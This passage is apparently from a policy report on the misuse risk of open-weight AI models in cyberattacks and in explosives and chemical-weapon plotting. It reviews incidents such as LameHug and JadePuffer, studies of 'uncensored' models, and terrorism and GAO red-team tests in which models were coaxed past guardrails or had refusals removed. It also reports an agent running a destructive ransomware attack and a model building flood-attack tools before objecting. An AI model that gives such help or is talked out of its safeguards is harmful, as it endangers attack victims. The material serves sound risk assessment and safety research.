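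Those agents used closed models, and the stronger one was Opus 4.6. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 on AISI's short tasks, so a novice using an open model could probably get similar results on RAND's challenges. K3.1 Pro makes this more likely, since it completed longer attacks without human help.

A novice can also make up for an unreliable model by trying again. With a 30% chance of success each time, five independent attempts would give an 83% chance of at least one success. Retrying works well on a test range, where failure has no consequences, but on a real network an early failure may alert someone who fixes the weakness, making later attempts less likely to succeed.

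Novices would still have to install the software, give the model suitable tools, choose a target and, in many cases, find a way into the network, all of which AISI's staff did for the models. Sperisen and colleagues think installation is becoming less of an obstacle, partly because chatbots can help with it. Novices would also find it hard to tell when a model had wrongly reported success.

### What an expert can direct

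An expert can help when a model gets stuck. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for Solving Offensive Security Challenges* (2024) tested six language models on hacking challenges and found that human feedback greatly reduced the failures. Many of the mistakes were simple, such as a faulty command or an empty answer, and a person who knew the subject could easily point them out.

Current models make fewer mistakes of this kind, but they still stall. An expert who watched GLM-5.2 stop at step 11 could work out whether it needed a missing fact, a new plan or a fresh start. The low prices also help experts, who could leave routine searching to a model that costs 28 cents a task and spend their own time on the difficult parts.

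Human direction doesn't always help, though. The DeepSeek model that Yu and colleagues tested scored about ten points higher on its own than people using it did on average, so some of them would apparently have scored higher by letting it work without them.

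## Who has used open models in real cyberattacks

Investigators have linked open-weight models to attacks by suspected state hackers, criminals and people working alone. In most documented cases, the attackers used the models for ordinary work they could have done some other way. Several of the best-known AI attacks of 2026 relied mainly on closed models, or on models that nobody has publicly identified.

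The word "open" causes confusion in accounts of these attacks because it can refer to the model or to the agent program, which an attacker usually needs to carry out the model's commands. Many agent programs are open source, but they work as easily with a closed model as with an open one, so an attack that uses an open-source agent may not involve an open-weight model.

### LameHug

On 10 July 2025 Ukraine's Computer Emergency Response Team, CERT-UA, discovered emails that carried malware to government bodies. The senders posed as ministry officials, using a genuine email account they had taken over. The malware, which CERT-UA called LameHug, gathered information about infected computers and copied documents from them.

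The LameHug malware contained written descriptions of what its creators wanted, rather than the ready-made commands found in most malware, and a language model turned them into Windows commands during the attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *New “LameHug” Malware Deploys AI-Generated Commands* identifies the model as Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. LameHug accessed it through Hugging Face's hosted service. MITRE's *LAMEHUG* (2026), an entry in a widely used catalogue of hackers' methods, describes LameHug as the first known malware to build AI directly into its attack.

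According to Security Affairs' *LameHug*, CERT-UA had "a moderate level of confidence" in linking the campaign to APT28, a hacking group that Russia's special services control. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes in *Russian "LameHug" malware uses GenAI to automate attacks* (2025) that CERT-UA did not explain its reasoning. MITRE later named APT28 without that caution, but its entry relies on earlier reports, so it isn't clearly independent confirmation. MITRE also records that LameHug sent stolen files to the attackers' servers, but does not give the number of victims.

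The state intelligence service behind APT28 chose a free, mid-sized coding model for LameHug, though it could have afforded a much better one. The model only had to write one-line commands to gather information about a computer and collect documents, and a stronger model would have done this no better. APT28's own programmers could have written the commands too, so the model probably raised the attack's chance of success very little. Its main advantage may have been concealment, because antivirus programs often look for known malicious instructions, and LameHug's instructions did not exist until the model wrote them.

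The attackers needed a hosted model because this one was too large to realistically hide in an email. At one byte per parameter, it takes up about 32 gigabytes, and an ordinary office computer would struggle to run it. Requests to Hugging Face might also have looked harmless on a network where people use the site for work.

But because the attackers used a hosted service, Hugging Face could have blocked their requests. Since the model was open-weight, the attackers could then have moved to another provider and kept using it, without having to test whether a different model wrote usable commands.

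LameHug may also have been an experiment, since a well-funded group can try a new technique on a real target before depending on it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*, published in November 2025, described a wider shift among attackers over the previous year, from using AI to save time to deploying AI-enabled malware in active operations.

### China-linked groups

In September 2026, Google said its analysts suspect that UNC6508, an espionage group with links to China, broke into organisations' cloud accounts and used the victims' computing power to run an open-weight model. The group had already targeted academic, medical and military research organisations in North America and kept access to some of their networks for more than a year, according to *Google Finds Chinese Hackers Running AI on Compromised Networks* (Ticong, 2026).

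This attribution is also uncertain, because Google only suspects that UNC6508 was responsible, and the group's links to China do not establish that it belongs to the Chinese government.

If the suspicion is right, no AI company could monitor UNC6508's requests, as The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026) explains. The group would also have avoided buying or renting hardware, and anyone who traced the machines would have found the victim's name on the account. The model's contribution to the espionage is much less clear, so the case is good evidence of why a state-backed group might want open weights but weak evidence of how much it gains from them.

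Some attackers also steal computing power. SiliconANGLE reports that in April 2026 an attacker used an exposed access token to start powerful graphics processors at a victim's expense. Similarly, if people run open models on their own servers and leave those servers open to the internet without a password, strangers can use the models for free, and the requests appear to come from the owner's server.

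TeamT5, a Taiwanese security company, says Chinese state-affiliated groups have more than doubled their attacks since they began using AI to do routine tasks and develop advanced malware, according to Bloomberg's *China’s Hackers Use DeepSeek for Attacks, Researchers Say* (2026). The researchers could not always tell which model a group used, but said DeepSeek's models were popular with Chinese hackers because they perform well and are easy to customise.

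Doubling the number of attacks could do a great deal of harm even if each attack were no more likely to succeed. But TeamT5 compared two periods, and AI may not have been the only thing that changed between them. The groups may have received more money or new orders, or investigators may have become better at spotting them. The finding makes it plausible that open models help experienced state hackers do more, but it doesn't show how much of the increase came from AI, or from open models in particular.

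### How criminals use modified models

The largest study of modified models in cybercrime counted models rather than attacks. In *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, meaning models without adequate safeguards against harmful answers. They could not test every model, because the site held about 700,000 in June 2024 and each took at least ten minutes to install, which would have taken one machine more than thirteen years.

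The researchers instead inferred which models were uncensored from how they were made. People who publish a model often state which model they started from and what data they trained it on. A model built from an uncensored one, or trained on harmful material, is probably uncensored too. The researchers mapped these relationships among 17,104 models and their training data. They started with 1,218 models already known to be uncensored and 171 labelled datasets, then trained a program to classify the rest, which identified 11,598 uncensored models.

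The team then tested 84 of these models, chosen at random, and all of them were uncensored. At 95% confidence, this means that no more than about 3.5% of the models, or some 400, were wrongly counted as uncensored. The count may still be too low, because the test did not measure how many uncensored models the program had missed.

The study's broad definition of "uncensored" causes more difficulty. Its most downloaded example, with over 19 million downloads, is Mistral-7B-v0.1, an ordinary model that Mistral published without built-in moderation. Nobody had to remove its refusals, so the figure of 11,598 is not strictly a count of modified models. Most of the people who downloaded Mistral-7B-v0.1 were probably developers who wanted a starting point for their own models, so its popularity is weak evidence of criminal use.

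Lin and colleagues found better evidence of misuse when they looked for services built on these models. They identified 52 web applications that used uncensored models, and another 229 open-source applications on the software-sharing site GitHub. Some offered help with hacking or malicious code, but many offered uncensored chat or sexual role-play. The team also found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums, where experienced users taught beginners how to build cheap substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, two AI services that criminals sell to each other.

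Still, 32 listings are few compared with 11,598 models, and the study does not connect any listing to a victim. It shows that criminals want uncensored models and can easily find them, but it doesn't measure how many attacks they carry out with these models or how much better those attacks are.

The study also suggests that removing models from Hugging Face would have a limited effect, because a third of the uncensored models had already spread to five other hosting platforms. At least a quarter of the open models behind the web applications were being used in breach of their licences.

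### JadePuffer

In July 2026 the cloud security company Sysdig described an extortion attack that a language model appeared to have run from beginning to end. Clark (2026), in *JADEPUFFER*, called it the first documented case of agentic ransomware and used the paper's title as a name for the unknown operator. The attacker used known techniques to enter through neglected software exposed to the internet and then attack a separate database server.

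Sysdig captured commands that encrypted 1,342 configuration records on the database server, deleted the originals and left a ransom demand. The commands also deleted whole databases. The encryption program created a key but never saved it or sent it to the operator, so the victim could not recover the records even by paying. According to a note in the attacker's code, the deleted data had been backed up, but Sysdig found no evidence of a copy.

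Sysdig had several reasons to think a model was directing the attack. The attack involved more than 600 distinct sets of commands. Many included written explanations of why each step was worthwhile, which human attackers seldom add to code they will use once. After one login failed, the attacker diagnosed the fault and issued a multi-step correction within 31 seconds. The attacker also responded sensibly to text that someone had planted on a target, which an ordinary scanning program would not have done.

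This is strong evidence that a model wrote and adapted the commands, but it does not rule out human involvement. Expel's *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (2026) quotes the security analyst Aaron Walton, who points out that a human still directed the model and seemed distinctly unskilled. Walton's evidence includes the missing key, which would make little sense for someone who hoped to be paid and to extort others later, and the lack of a Bitcoin address. Sysdig did find an address in the ransom demand, but Bitcoin's documentation uses the same one as an example, so the model may have copied it from its training data. The address also belongs to a working wallet, and Sysdig could not tell whether the operator controlled it.

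Nobody has established which model JadePuffer used. Sysdig could not see how the operator had set up the agent. The attacker searched the first machine for passwords to several AI services, including those of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek, but this indicates only what the attacker wanted to steal. The agent could have used an open-weight model, or a closed one through a stolen account. The case is therefore evidence that agents can help a careless operator do serious damage, but it doesn't help us estimate the marginal risk of open weights.

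### Other largely automated attacks

It is also unclear whether attackers used an open-weight model in two other prominent cases. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) mentions that someone hacked Thailand's Ministry of Finance with an open-source agent program, but this does not show whether the model was open too. In September, according to The Hacker News, Google reported that a financially motivated group had used a team of agents to compromise thousands of login credentials in under six hours.

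CrowdStrike's *Counter Adversary Operations* reports that an unknown attacker used an AI hacking tool called ARTEX against South Korean financial organisations and took data. The model known to have been used was Claude, which is closed. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026) links to an account of the case in which researchers found records of Claude sessions among the attacker's files.

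In October 2026, the American security company CrowdStrike published much clearer evidence about which models were used. It studied four groups that had left their AI systems exposed on the internet, where researchers could see what the groups were doing and the models they were using. According to Bot Mutiny's summary of a WIRED article, the groups used mostly Claude models and some DeepSeek models between May and August.

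| Group's language | Models identified | Reported victims |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English | Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V4 Pro | At least 15 organisations, in a campaign against Argentine health care |
| Chinese | Mainly Claude Opus 4.8; also Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek Chat | Government targets in Brazil and Colombia |
| Russian | Not listed separately | Several targets |
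| Indonesian | Not listed separately | Several Indonesian government sites, one Bangladeshi government site and some private organisations |

It is unclear from the groups' languages whom they worked for. The Russian-speaking group is the easiest to class as criminal because it seemed to want money. The Chinese-speaking group attacked governments, as a state's hackers might, but also retailers and travel companies.

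CrowdStrike saw evidence that the Spanish- and English-speaking group had stolen medical records from at least one victim. The groups used no new software flaws, only weaknesses that the victims could have fixed. Adam Meyers of CrowdStrike told WIRED that people did some of the early probing and then used AI to attack on a large scale. The models let the groups attack faster and in greater volume.

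Two of the groups used both DeepSeek and Claude, so it is hard to separate the models' contributions. They may have combined the two to save money. *Agentic AI helps hackers level up, even without detailed instructions* (Geller, 2026) reports CrowdStrike's conclusion that the main barrier to expanding such a campaign is the token budget rather than difficult engineering. The Spanish- and English-speaking group used both DeepSeek V4 Pro and Opus 4.5, and AISI had found the DeepSeek model far cheaper. A group with a limited budget might well give its routine work to the cheaper model, but nobody has reported how this group divided the tasks.

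If that is what happened, the group valued open weights because they lower prices, and it may have used a hosting provider rather than running the model itself. So the evidence that the groups used DeepSeek models doesn't show that they escaped a provider's monitoring.

### People working alone

In July 2026, researchers at Unit 42, part of the security company Palo Alto Networks, described one person's attacks in detail. The attacker spoke Chinese, lived in Zhuhai, China, and claimed to be a security researcher, according to *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* (Poireault, 2026). Unit 42 linked the attacks to the person's online aliases and identified the main model as one of DeepSeek's. An agent program used the model to look for known software flaws and try to exploit them. Poireault does not say whether the attacker ran the model privately or paid for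 hosted access.

Unit 42 listed three automated break-in attempts by the AI, all of which failed because the targets required a login or had disabled a vulnerable feature. The user had more success working by hand, taking data from one system and running commands on another. Unit 42 concluded that the campaign had limited impact and did not fully compromise any of its intended targets.

Andy Piazza of Unit 42 nevertheless said that AI had dramatically increased the campaign's speed and scale. This fits with the failures, because a model can scan far more systems than a person can and still fail to break into them, so counting the scanned systems would greatly exaggerate the harm. Piazza placed more weight on where such efforts were heading, since the attacker was still improving the tools. The attacker had also set up several other Chinese models and tried closed ones from Anthropic and OpenAI,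 apparently to find out which worked best.

This attacker had some expertise, so the case is little evidence of what novices can do. The Indonesian-speaking group in CrowdStrike's study was closer to novices. It was the least sophisticated of the four and relied on basic, publicly available tools, but still broke into several government sites. CrowdStrike expects low-skilled hackers to become much more dangerous over the following year. It is unclear from the available summaries how far the Indonesian-speaking group relied on DeepSeek rather than Claude. The Ethiopian hacker, another low-skilled attacker, used closed models.

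There is little public evidence that unskilled individuals have done serious damage mainly with open-weight models. Some may have done so without being caught, or unskilled attackers may find closed models easier to use.

### Infected "uncensored" models

Someone who downloads a modified model may also become a victim. On 26 November 2026, a security researcher scanned all 3.27 million public model collections on Hugging Face and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. In *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, Düzgün (2026) attributes the five models to two actors, known only by their account names. The actor behind the larger campaign published two "uncensored" models containing a hidden program that could give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer.

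The word "victims" in the article's title is too strong. Hugging Face counts downloads, and one person can download a file several times. Downloading a file did not by itself infect a computer. Until the day of the scan, the files in the larger campaign lacked the feature meant to trick users into starting the hidden program, so many people may have downloaded them without it. The scan found a real threat but did not confirm any infections.

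The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million, or about one in 650,000. This rate doesn't measure the risk of downloading an uncensored model, because most of the scanned models were probably of other kinds and the scan looked for particular methods of attack. The finding also comes from one researcher, who offers a free tool for detecting these files.

A model without refusals was sensible bait for the attackers to choose, because anyone looking for one has to trust a stranger's files, and someone planning a crime may be reluctant to report an infection. The victims could equally include security researchers or writers of adult fiction, who may also want such models. The risk of infection might put off some low-skilled users, but skilled ones could inspect the files or modify a model themselves.

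### Attackers' logs from closed services

Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the technology company Cisco, has studied attackers' use of AI more directly by collecting logs from their computers. The logs recorded attackers' requests through programs such as Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini. They concern cloud-based AI services, so they show what closed models with guardrails can do for attackers.

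In *Keep going, bro. You've got this!*, Biasini (2026) sorts the attackers' uses of the models into three kinds. Some attackers had the models write malicious software, others used them to expand criminal operations, and many used them to look for security flaws. Most got the models to comply without any sophisticated technique. One model objected to helping a person flood websites with traffic to knock them offline, but only after it had built the tools.

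If closed models already help most attackers who ask, an open-weight model of the same ability adds less risk. The findings are less informative about subjects that closed developers filter much more strictly. They also come from people who chose to use closed services, so anyone who had left those services for a private model would be harder to find in such logs.

Talos saw one person switch to an uncensored version of a model after the original refused a task, and the uncensored version completed it. That version was probably open-weight, since customers can't permanently remove a closed model's refusals. Removing the refusals made a difference in this case, but one example can't show how often this happens.

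In the logs, novices built malicious tools that worked, but the tools had limited functions and the novices could not improve them much. Skilled attackers used the same models to produce far more complex software. Biasini and his colleagues concluded that an attacker's existing skill largely determines what AI can do for them. This fits the Unit 42 case, in which the person succeeded where the agent had failed. JadePuffer fits less well, because its operator seems to have been unskilled and still destroyed a company's data, though destroying data takes less skill than making money from it.

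### Why private use leaves little trace

The public record is biased towards closed models because their developers can see misuse and report it. For example, *Anthropic says AI now lets lone operators run state-level hacking campaigns* (Riley, 2026) reports a warning that Anthropic issued in September 2026. Developers of open-weight models cannot see how people use private copies.

Happe and colleagues based their review of how attackers misuse language models on reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and noted that neutral statistics on the use of language models are scarce. A review based on these companies' reports will find a good deal of misuse of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini whether or not attackers prefer them.

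Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on Gemini, the group's own research and break-ins investigated by Google's Mandiant unit, so it can cover somewhat more than the activity of Google's own customers. Investigators of a break-in can find a model that the attacker ran on the victim's machines, as UNC6508 is suspected of doing. They will rarely see a model on the attacker's own computer, which leaves only the attack itself to examine. Even if the attack includes code that a model wrote, the code may not reveal which model wrote it.

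Suppose 500 attackers use closed models and 500 use open ones, and investigators discover 20% of the first group but only 2% of the second. The record would contain 100 cases involving closed models and 10 involving open ones, although equal numbers of attackers used each.

The record could also look the same if attackers really do prefer closed models. If 500 attackers used closed models, 50 used open ones and investigators discovered 20% of each group, they would again find 100 closed-model cases and 10 open-model cases. The shortage of open-model cases is therefore poor evidence that misuse of open models is rare, but it isn't evidence that much of it is hidden.

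CrowdStrike's study helps distinguish between these possibilities because it did not depend on a developer's records. The researchers examined the attackers' own exposed systems, where they could see both open and closed models, and found mostly Claude. This suggests that attackers' apparent use of closed models is not just a result of better reporting.

Four groups are a very small sample, and all four had carelessly left their systems open. Talos likewise relied on attackers who left their logs where researchers could collect them. A disciplined state agency running a model on an isolated network would probably appear in neither study. Lee (2026) argues in *Dark models* that AI is making Chinese cyberattacks harder to detect and punish. If so, the most capable users of open models may be the least likely to be documented.

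The recorded attacks also don't reflect the latest models. The four groups CrowdStrike described were active between May and August 2026 and almost always used older models rather than the best available. Moonshot didn't publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, a much stronger open model, until November, so attackers' preference for Claude that summer is weak evidence of what they will choose now.

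## Explosives and dangerous chemistry

A language model cannot make a bomb or a chemical weapon by itself, whereas an AI agent can carry out a cyberattack alone because every step takes place on a computer. The model can only advise a person, who still has to obtain materials, do the practical work and use the weapon before an accident or the police stop them. Researchers have studied the advice far more than the practical work, partly because a trial in which volunteers made real weapons would be dangerous and, in most countries, illegal.

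### What models know about chemistry

AISI has asked leading models more than 280 open-ended chemistry questions and a similar number of biology questions. They cover experiment design, laboratory techniques and general knowledge. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored only 48% in chemistry and 38% in biology.

AISI reported that by 2025 the best models outperformed these experts, with a score about 60% higher than the experts' in biology. Chemistry scores were lower, but the gap was closing quickly. On questions about why an experiment had gone wrong, every leading model that AISI tested did better than the experts, who scored 38% in chemistry. Models could also interpret photographs of laboratory work, including arrangements of glassware, so a user doesn't have to describe a problem in technical language.

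AISI's best evidence about non-experts is also from biology. People who used leading models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory procedure as people who had only the internet. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so if 20% of the internet group had succeeded, about 54% of the model group would have. This result covers only written procedures in one part of biology and is not an estimate for chemistry.

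AISI published these results for "frontier" models up to October 2025 without naming the models. Closed models led the field throughout that period, so the top scores almost certainly belong to them. AISI cites outside data that put open models four to eight months behind in general ability. On that estimate, open models probably reached the same level of chemistry knowledge during 2026, although the gap in chemistry may differ from the general one.

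The questions test ordinary chemistry, which is useful to students and drug companies as well as attackers. A high score therefore suggests a model could explain a dangerous procedure, but it doesn't measure whether the model would, or whether a user could follow the explanation.

### The terrorism benchmark

Tech Against Terrorism, a London non-profit that works to disrupt terrorist activity online, has run the largest public tests of whether models will help terrorists. Its *AI TERRORISM BLIND SPOT* (2026) announced the results of a pilot in July. The organisation paid for the work itself and wrote the prompts from its knowledge of real terrorist activity.

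Testers asked each model one question at a time, in English, and graded the reply. They didn't use any special technique to get round refusals or ask again when a model refused. They stated a harmful purpose in some prompts, a harmless purpose in others and no purpose in the rest.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Models tested | 27, of which 23 were open-weight and 4 closed |
| Responses graded | Nearly 2,500 |
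| Kinds of misuse covered | 26 of about 150 that the organisation had listed |
| Full refusals | 57% |
| Replies that began with a refusal and then helped anyway | 15% |
| Replies that gave usable help beyond an ordinary web search | About a third |
| Refusals of questions about explosives | About 80% |
| Models with at least one answer beyond public sources on chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons | 15 of 27 |

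Nine of those 15 models gave answers that the graders considered accurate and detailed enough to act on. About 43% of all replies were not full refusals. About a third of all replies gave usable help, and roughly a tenth stopped short of a full refusal but told the user little that was useful.

Models refused questions about explosives more reliably than many other questions, which suggests that developers had concentrated on the most obvious dangers. Models helped with the same technical request 17% of the time when the user stated one purpose and 42% of the time when the user stated another. They seem to have relied heavily on what users said about themselves, which a model can't check.

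Two of the 23 open models were versions that other people had modified and published, and they complied with 89% and 100% of requests. Assuming every model answered the same number of questions, the other 25 models fully refused about 61% of the time, so the modified pair had only a small effect on the overall figure.

### The baseline, the grading and the four closed models

To judge whether an answer went beyond public sources, Tech Against Terrorism had an AI agent run equivalent web searches. It then compared the model's answer with what a competent person could have collected in a similar time. This is better than having no baseline, the fault Kapoor and colleagues found in earlier studies of biological weapons.

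Because language models learn largely from public text, an answer "beyond public sources" may contain only material that the searching agent missed or had no time to find, and that a patient person might have found in a library. The baseline could also overstate what a novice would find, since a novice may be much worse at searching than the competent person the testers had in mind.

The baseline contains no closed model, so the pilot can't measure the marginal risk of publishing weights. It also compares written answers, not how well people do with them, and a reader may be unable to use an answer even if it is better than a web page.

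The grading involves judgement too. Experts could reasonably disagree about whether an answer is detailed enough to help, and graders who read a procedure can't be sure that it would work. The count of 15 models is especially sensitive because a single qualifying answer adds a model to it. A model with a 3% chance of giving a qualifying answer to each question would have a 46% chance of giving at least one in 20 questions. The count is useful for showing whether models ever give such answers, but it is a poor measure of how often they do.

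Tech Against Terrorism concluded that being open or closed did not separate the safe models from the unsafe ones. Claude, which is closed, and Falcon3, an open model from the United Arab Emirates, ranked safest, so not every open model refuses less than every closed one. The sample had only four closed models, too few to show that the two groups refuse equally often, because one unusually good or bad model would shift the closed average a lot. Open models made up 85% of the sample, so the overall figures mostly describe them.

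As the organisation points out, the pilot probably understates what a persistent user could get, because people can rephrase a request or ask follow-up questions. For closed models it may also overstate the danger, because it measured replies to separate questions, whereas a real customer who sent dozens of questions about attacks might lose the account.

Tech Against Terrorism has some stake in how people receive the results, since it offers to help developers use its list of terrorist activities in their own testing. It found that an open model was among the safest, which is some reassurance that it didn't set out to condemn open release.

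### A larger test in October 2026

In October the organisation reported on more than 130 models. Three in five failed, according to CBS News' *Researchers asked AI models to help with terrorist operations* (2026). A model failed if it scored below 90 out of 100 or gave one complete, specific answer about a mass-casualty subject. This standard is demanding, because a model that refused hundreds of requests would still fail if it gave one such answer. It may be a sensible target for developers, but the share of models that readily help terrorists could be lower than the 60% that failed.

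Kitson (2026), in *Almost two-thirds of AI systems fail terrorism-related safety tests*, reports that every modified model failed. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B scored 97 as released and about 3 after someone had removed its refusals. The two versions share nearly all their training, so the difference comes almost entirely from the missing refusals. But Llama 3.1 8B is a small model from 2024, and a model that complies with requests but has a weak grasp of chemistry may give wrong answers. Someone who wants good chemistry without refusals would need a modified version of a much larger model.

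The organisation also counted more than 29,000 collections on Hugging Face that advertised models without safety measures. It found no evidence that extremist groups were using such models, apart from one extremist chatbot. Private use leaves few traces, so the lack of evidence is only modestly reassuring.

Adam Hadley, the executive director of Tech Against Terrorism, wants developers to try to remove their own models' refusals before release and publish the results. He has said he knows of no major open-weight release that came with such a test. OpenAI's 2025 study of gpt-oss is an exception, although it covered biology and hacking rather than explosives or chemical weapons.

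### The search-engine objection

Sceptics reply to findings like these that a terrorist could get the same information from a search engine. If so, the model provides almost no uplift over the best alternative. The objection is strongest for explosives, because people built bombs from published instructions long before language models existed. It also had official support in 2024, when NTIA found that no model offered uplift over internet sources for CBRN weapons.

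Hadley responds to the objection partly by citing the pilot's own comparison, in which 15 models did better than a search. He also argues that the objection assumes a single piece of information turns someone who can't build a weapon into someone who can. In his view, many small contributions matter more. A model can gather scattered facts, correct a misunderstanding, answer follow-up questions and encourage a person who is having doubts. Over a long conversation, these contributions could add up, even if the model never provides full instructions.

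The argument that a model can help by gathering and correcting information is persuasive. A search engine returns good and bad advice together, and a novice often can't tell which is which. A capable model could help them choose, but it could also present false information as certain, which might injure the person who relies on it or ruin the attempt.

The argument about encouragement is plausible but has less support. The pilot used single questions, so it couldn't detect an effect that builds up over a long exchange. Encouragement also isn't unique to open models, since people have long conversations with closed chatbots too. However, the company that runs a closed chatbot can at least look for users who are planning violence.

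### Efficiency or new abilities

In *Will Generative AI Fundamentally Change Terrorist Threats*, Glazzard, McIlhatton and Martin (2026) accept that terrorists use AI and will use it more. They argue that it makes existing activities faster and cheaper without giving terrorists new abilities. They find clear gains in propaganda and in research on targets, but little evidence that anyone has used a language model to develop a new method of attack.

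Their case rests on history as well as on the lack of examples. Terrorists have usually preferred cheap, reliable and familiar tools, and when they have innovated, they have mostly found new uses for everyday objects. In the deadliest terrorist attack in the United States since 2001, one gunman with no training from a terrorist group killed 49 people in Orlando in 2016. Glazzard and colleagues also recall that presidents and prime ministers warned of terrorists with weapons of mass destruction and of devastating terrorist cyberattacks, but they say that no one has yet confidently traced a destructive cyberattack to a terrorist organisation.

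Hadley agrees with most of this reasoning but draws the opposite conclusion, because a modified open-weight model on a private computer is cheap, adaptable and hard to detect, qualities that terrorists have looked for in other tools. This is a good argument that terrorists may adopt such models, but a weaker one that the models will make their attacks deadlier. It also applies better to small models than to the largest ones, which few terrorists could run privately.

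The distinction between efficiency and ability is also not sharp. If a man would give up after a month of confusing research, a model that cuts the research to a week saves him time and so lets him complete a step he would otherwise have abandoned. The same saving would matter much less to an organisation with patient, experienced bomb-makers.

CSIS's *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Terrorism* predicts that the effect will be "cumulative rather than revolutionary" and that terrorists will rely on commercial models and open tools instead of building their own. This middle view seems the best supported at present. It allows for real harm from many small improvements without assuming a dramatic new weapon that nobody has yet produced.

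### Tests of closed chatbots and the missing trial

In November 2026 the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress, released the results of an undercover test of ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, all of which are closed services. ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026) reports that investigators randomly assigned each service to one of two scenarios, an attack with explosives or an attack on the electricity grid. They used well-known techniques to get round the guardrails, and in under 12 hours every service produced a plan that GAO judged viable.

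GAO checked the plans through its own research and surveillance and by consulting the commander of a fire department's bomb squad, so its assessment of their accuracy is more reliable than one based on the text alone. But it tested each service only once, so the result can't show how often an attempt would succeed. It had no comparison group using a search engine, and nobody carried out a plan. The companies told GAO that they had improved their safeguards since the tests in the spring.

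GAO's test is relevant to open-weight models mainly as evidence of what people can already get from closed services. If they can get such plans there, an open model of similar ability adds less risk. AISI has found ways round the safeguards of every system it has tested, and says this is often much easier for subjects other than biological weapons, which companies guard against most heavily. The safeguards on closed models may therefore be a smaller obstacle for someone interested in explosives than for someone interested in a virus. Getting round them still takes some effort, and the company keeps a record.

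A controlled trial could give better evidence of whether open-weight models help people make explosives or chemical weapons, but it is unclear whether anyone has published one. The trials by RAND, Yu and colleagues, and Active Site concerned hacking or laboratory biology, and Gupta and colleagues studied only written plans for CBRN weapons. A government may have run such a trial and kept the results secret.

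Researchers could measure how much open models help attackers in a trial that doesn't require anyone to make a weapon. They could choose harmless laboratory tasks that demand similar skill, then give one group a modified open model, a second a closed model with its guardrails on and a third only a search engine. The difference between the first two groups' results would estimate what open release adds. The trial would probably overstate how often attackers succeed, because participants wouldn't face a real attacker's fear, need for secrecy or difficulty obtaining materials.

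### Plots and bombings

Tech Against Terrorism records public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant. By July 2026 it had counted more than 30, involving at least 11 AI tools and linked to more than 70 deaths. The count includes mass violence that was not terrorism. A death is linked to AI if the attacker used it, even if the victim would have died without it. The total therefore shows that attackers find AI useful or convenient, but it can't measure uplift.

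On 1 January 2025 a man blew up a Tesla Cybertruck outside a hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven people had minor injuries. Records from the investigation showed that he had used ChatGPT, a closed system, to look for guidance on explosives and on avoiding the police, according to ASIS International, an association of security professionals. There is no good evidence that ChatGPT changed the outcome. The man was a serving US Army special forces soldier, so he may already have known something about explosives, and OpenAI said that its chatbot had given him only publicly available information, along with warnings.

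In May 2025 a man died when he bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, injuring four other people. Federal investigators said he had consulted an AI chat program about explosives. Their announcement didn't name the program, so it can't be classed as an open-weight or closed model. Prosecutors charged a second man with supplying materials, which a chatbot couldn't have done. Investigators did not establish that the bomber would have failed without the program.

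*AI models provide assistance to terror attacks* (McElroy, 2026) reports a third case, in which Tech Against Terrorism found that a cell aligned with al-Qaeda used ChatGPT to research bomb-making before a deadly explosion in New Delhi in November 2025. The tool was again closed rather than open-weight, and the research may have added little to what the cell could have learned elsewhere.

The most detailed account of a terrorist organisation's use of AI comes from Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University, who interviewed 27 former members of Boko Haram, a jihadist group in Nigeria. They described using AI to plan attacks and work on explosives, and said that members of Islamic State had trained them in person. Juelich (2026) argues in *Terrorists Aren’t Waiting for AI Safety to Catch Up* that the group has made AI part of its combat and daily operations.

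Former members may misremember or exaggerate, and their accounts don't show how well the AI's advice worked. But the accounts weaken the idea that terrorist organisations are too cautious or old-fashioned to use AI for anything beyond propaganda.

None of these cases is known to have involved an open-weight model. As with cyberattacks, investigators can detect the use of a closed service more easily than the use of an open-weight model, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there have been none.

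### Why knowledge is not enough

Someone who understands how a weapon works still has to make one. Suppliers may report a suspicious order or refuse to sell them materials. Practical chemistry also depends on skills that people learn by doing, such as noticing that something looks wrong and knowing whether to stop. The attacker usually has to work in secret, without a supervisor or proper facilities, and may not be able to test the result without attracting attention.

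An invented example shows how these difficulties limit the value of advice. Suppose an attacker must succeed at four stages.

| Stage | Chance without a model | Chance with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Learn what to do | 40% | 80% |
| Obtain what is needed | 50% | 50% |
| Make it work | 30% | 30% |
| Carry out the attack | 60% | 60% |
| All four | 3.6% | 7.2% |

The model doubles the overall chance of success, but only from 3.6% to 7.2%. Even perfect knowledge would raise it to only 9%, because the other three stages would stop most attempts. The risk still deserves attention, because the doubling would matter a great deal if many people tried.

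A model may also help with the later stages by suggesting why a procedure failed, and AISI's results indicate that leading models are good at this. In AISI's internal studies, novices with a language model succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and those who used it more were more likely to succeed, though they may have been more determined to begin with. Active Site found that using a model gave no significant advantage over using the internet on its full set of core tasks. The practical barrier is therefore real, but better models could lower it.

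Individuals have often made crude bombs by themselves, so a model may save them time or reduce their mistakes without being essential. Chemical weapons that can kill many people demand far more practical skill, and Glazzard and colleagues say they are rare largely because they are hard to make and use.

### Aum Shinrikyo

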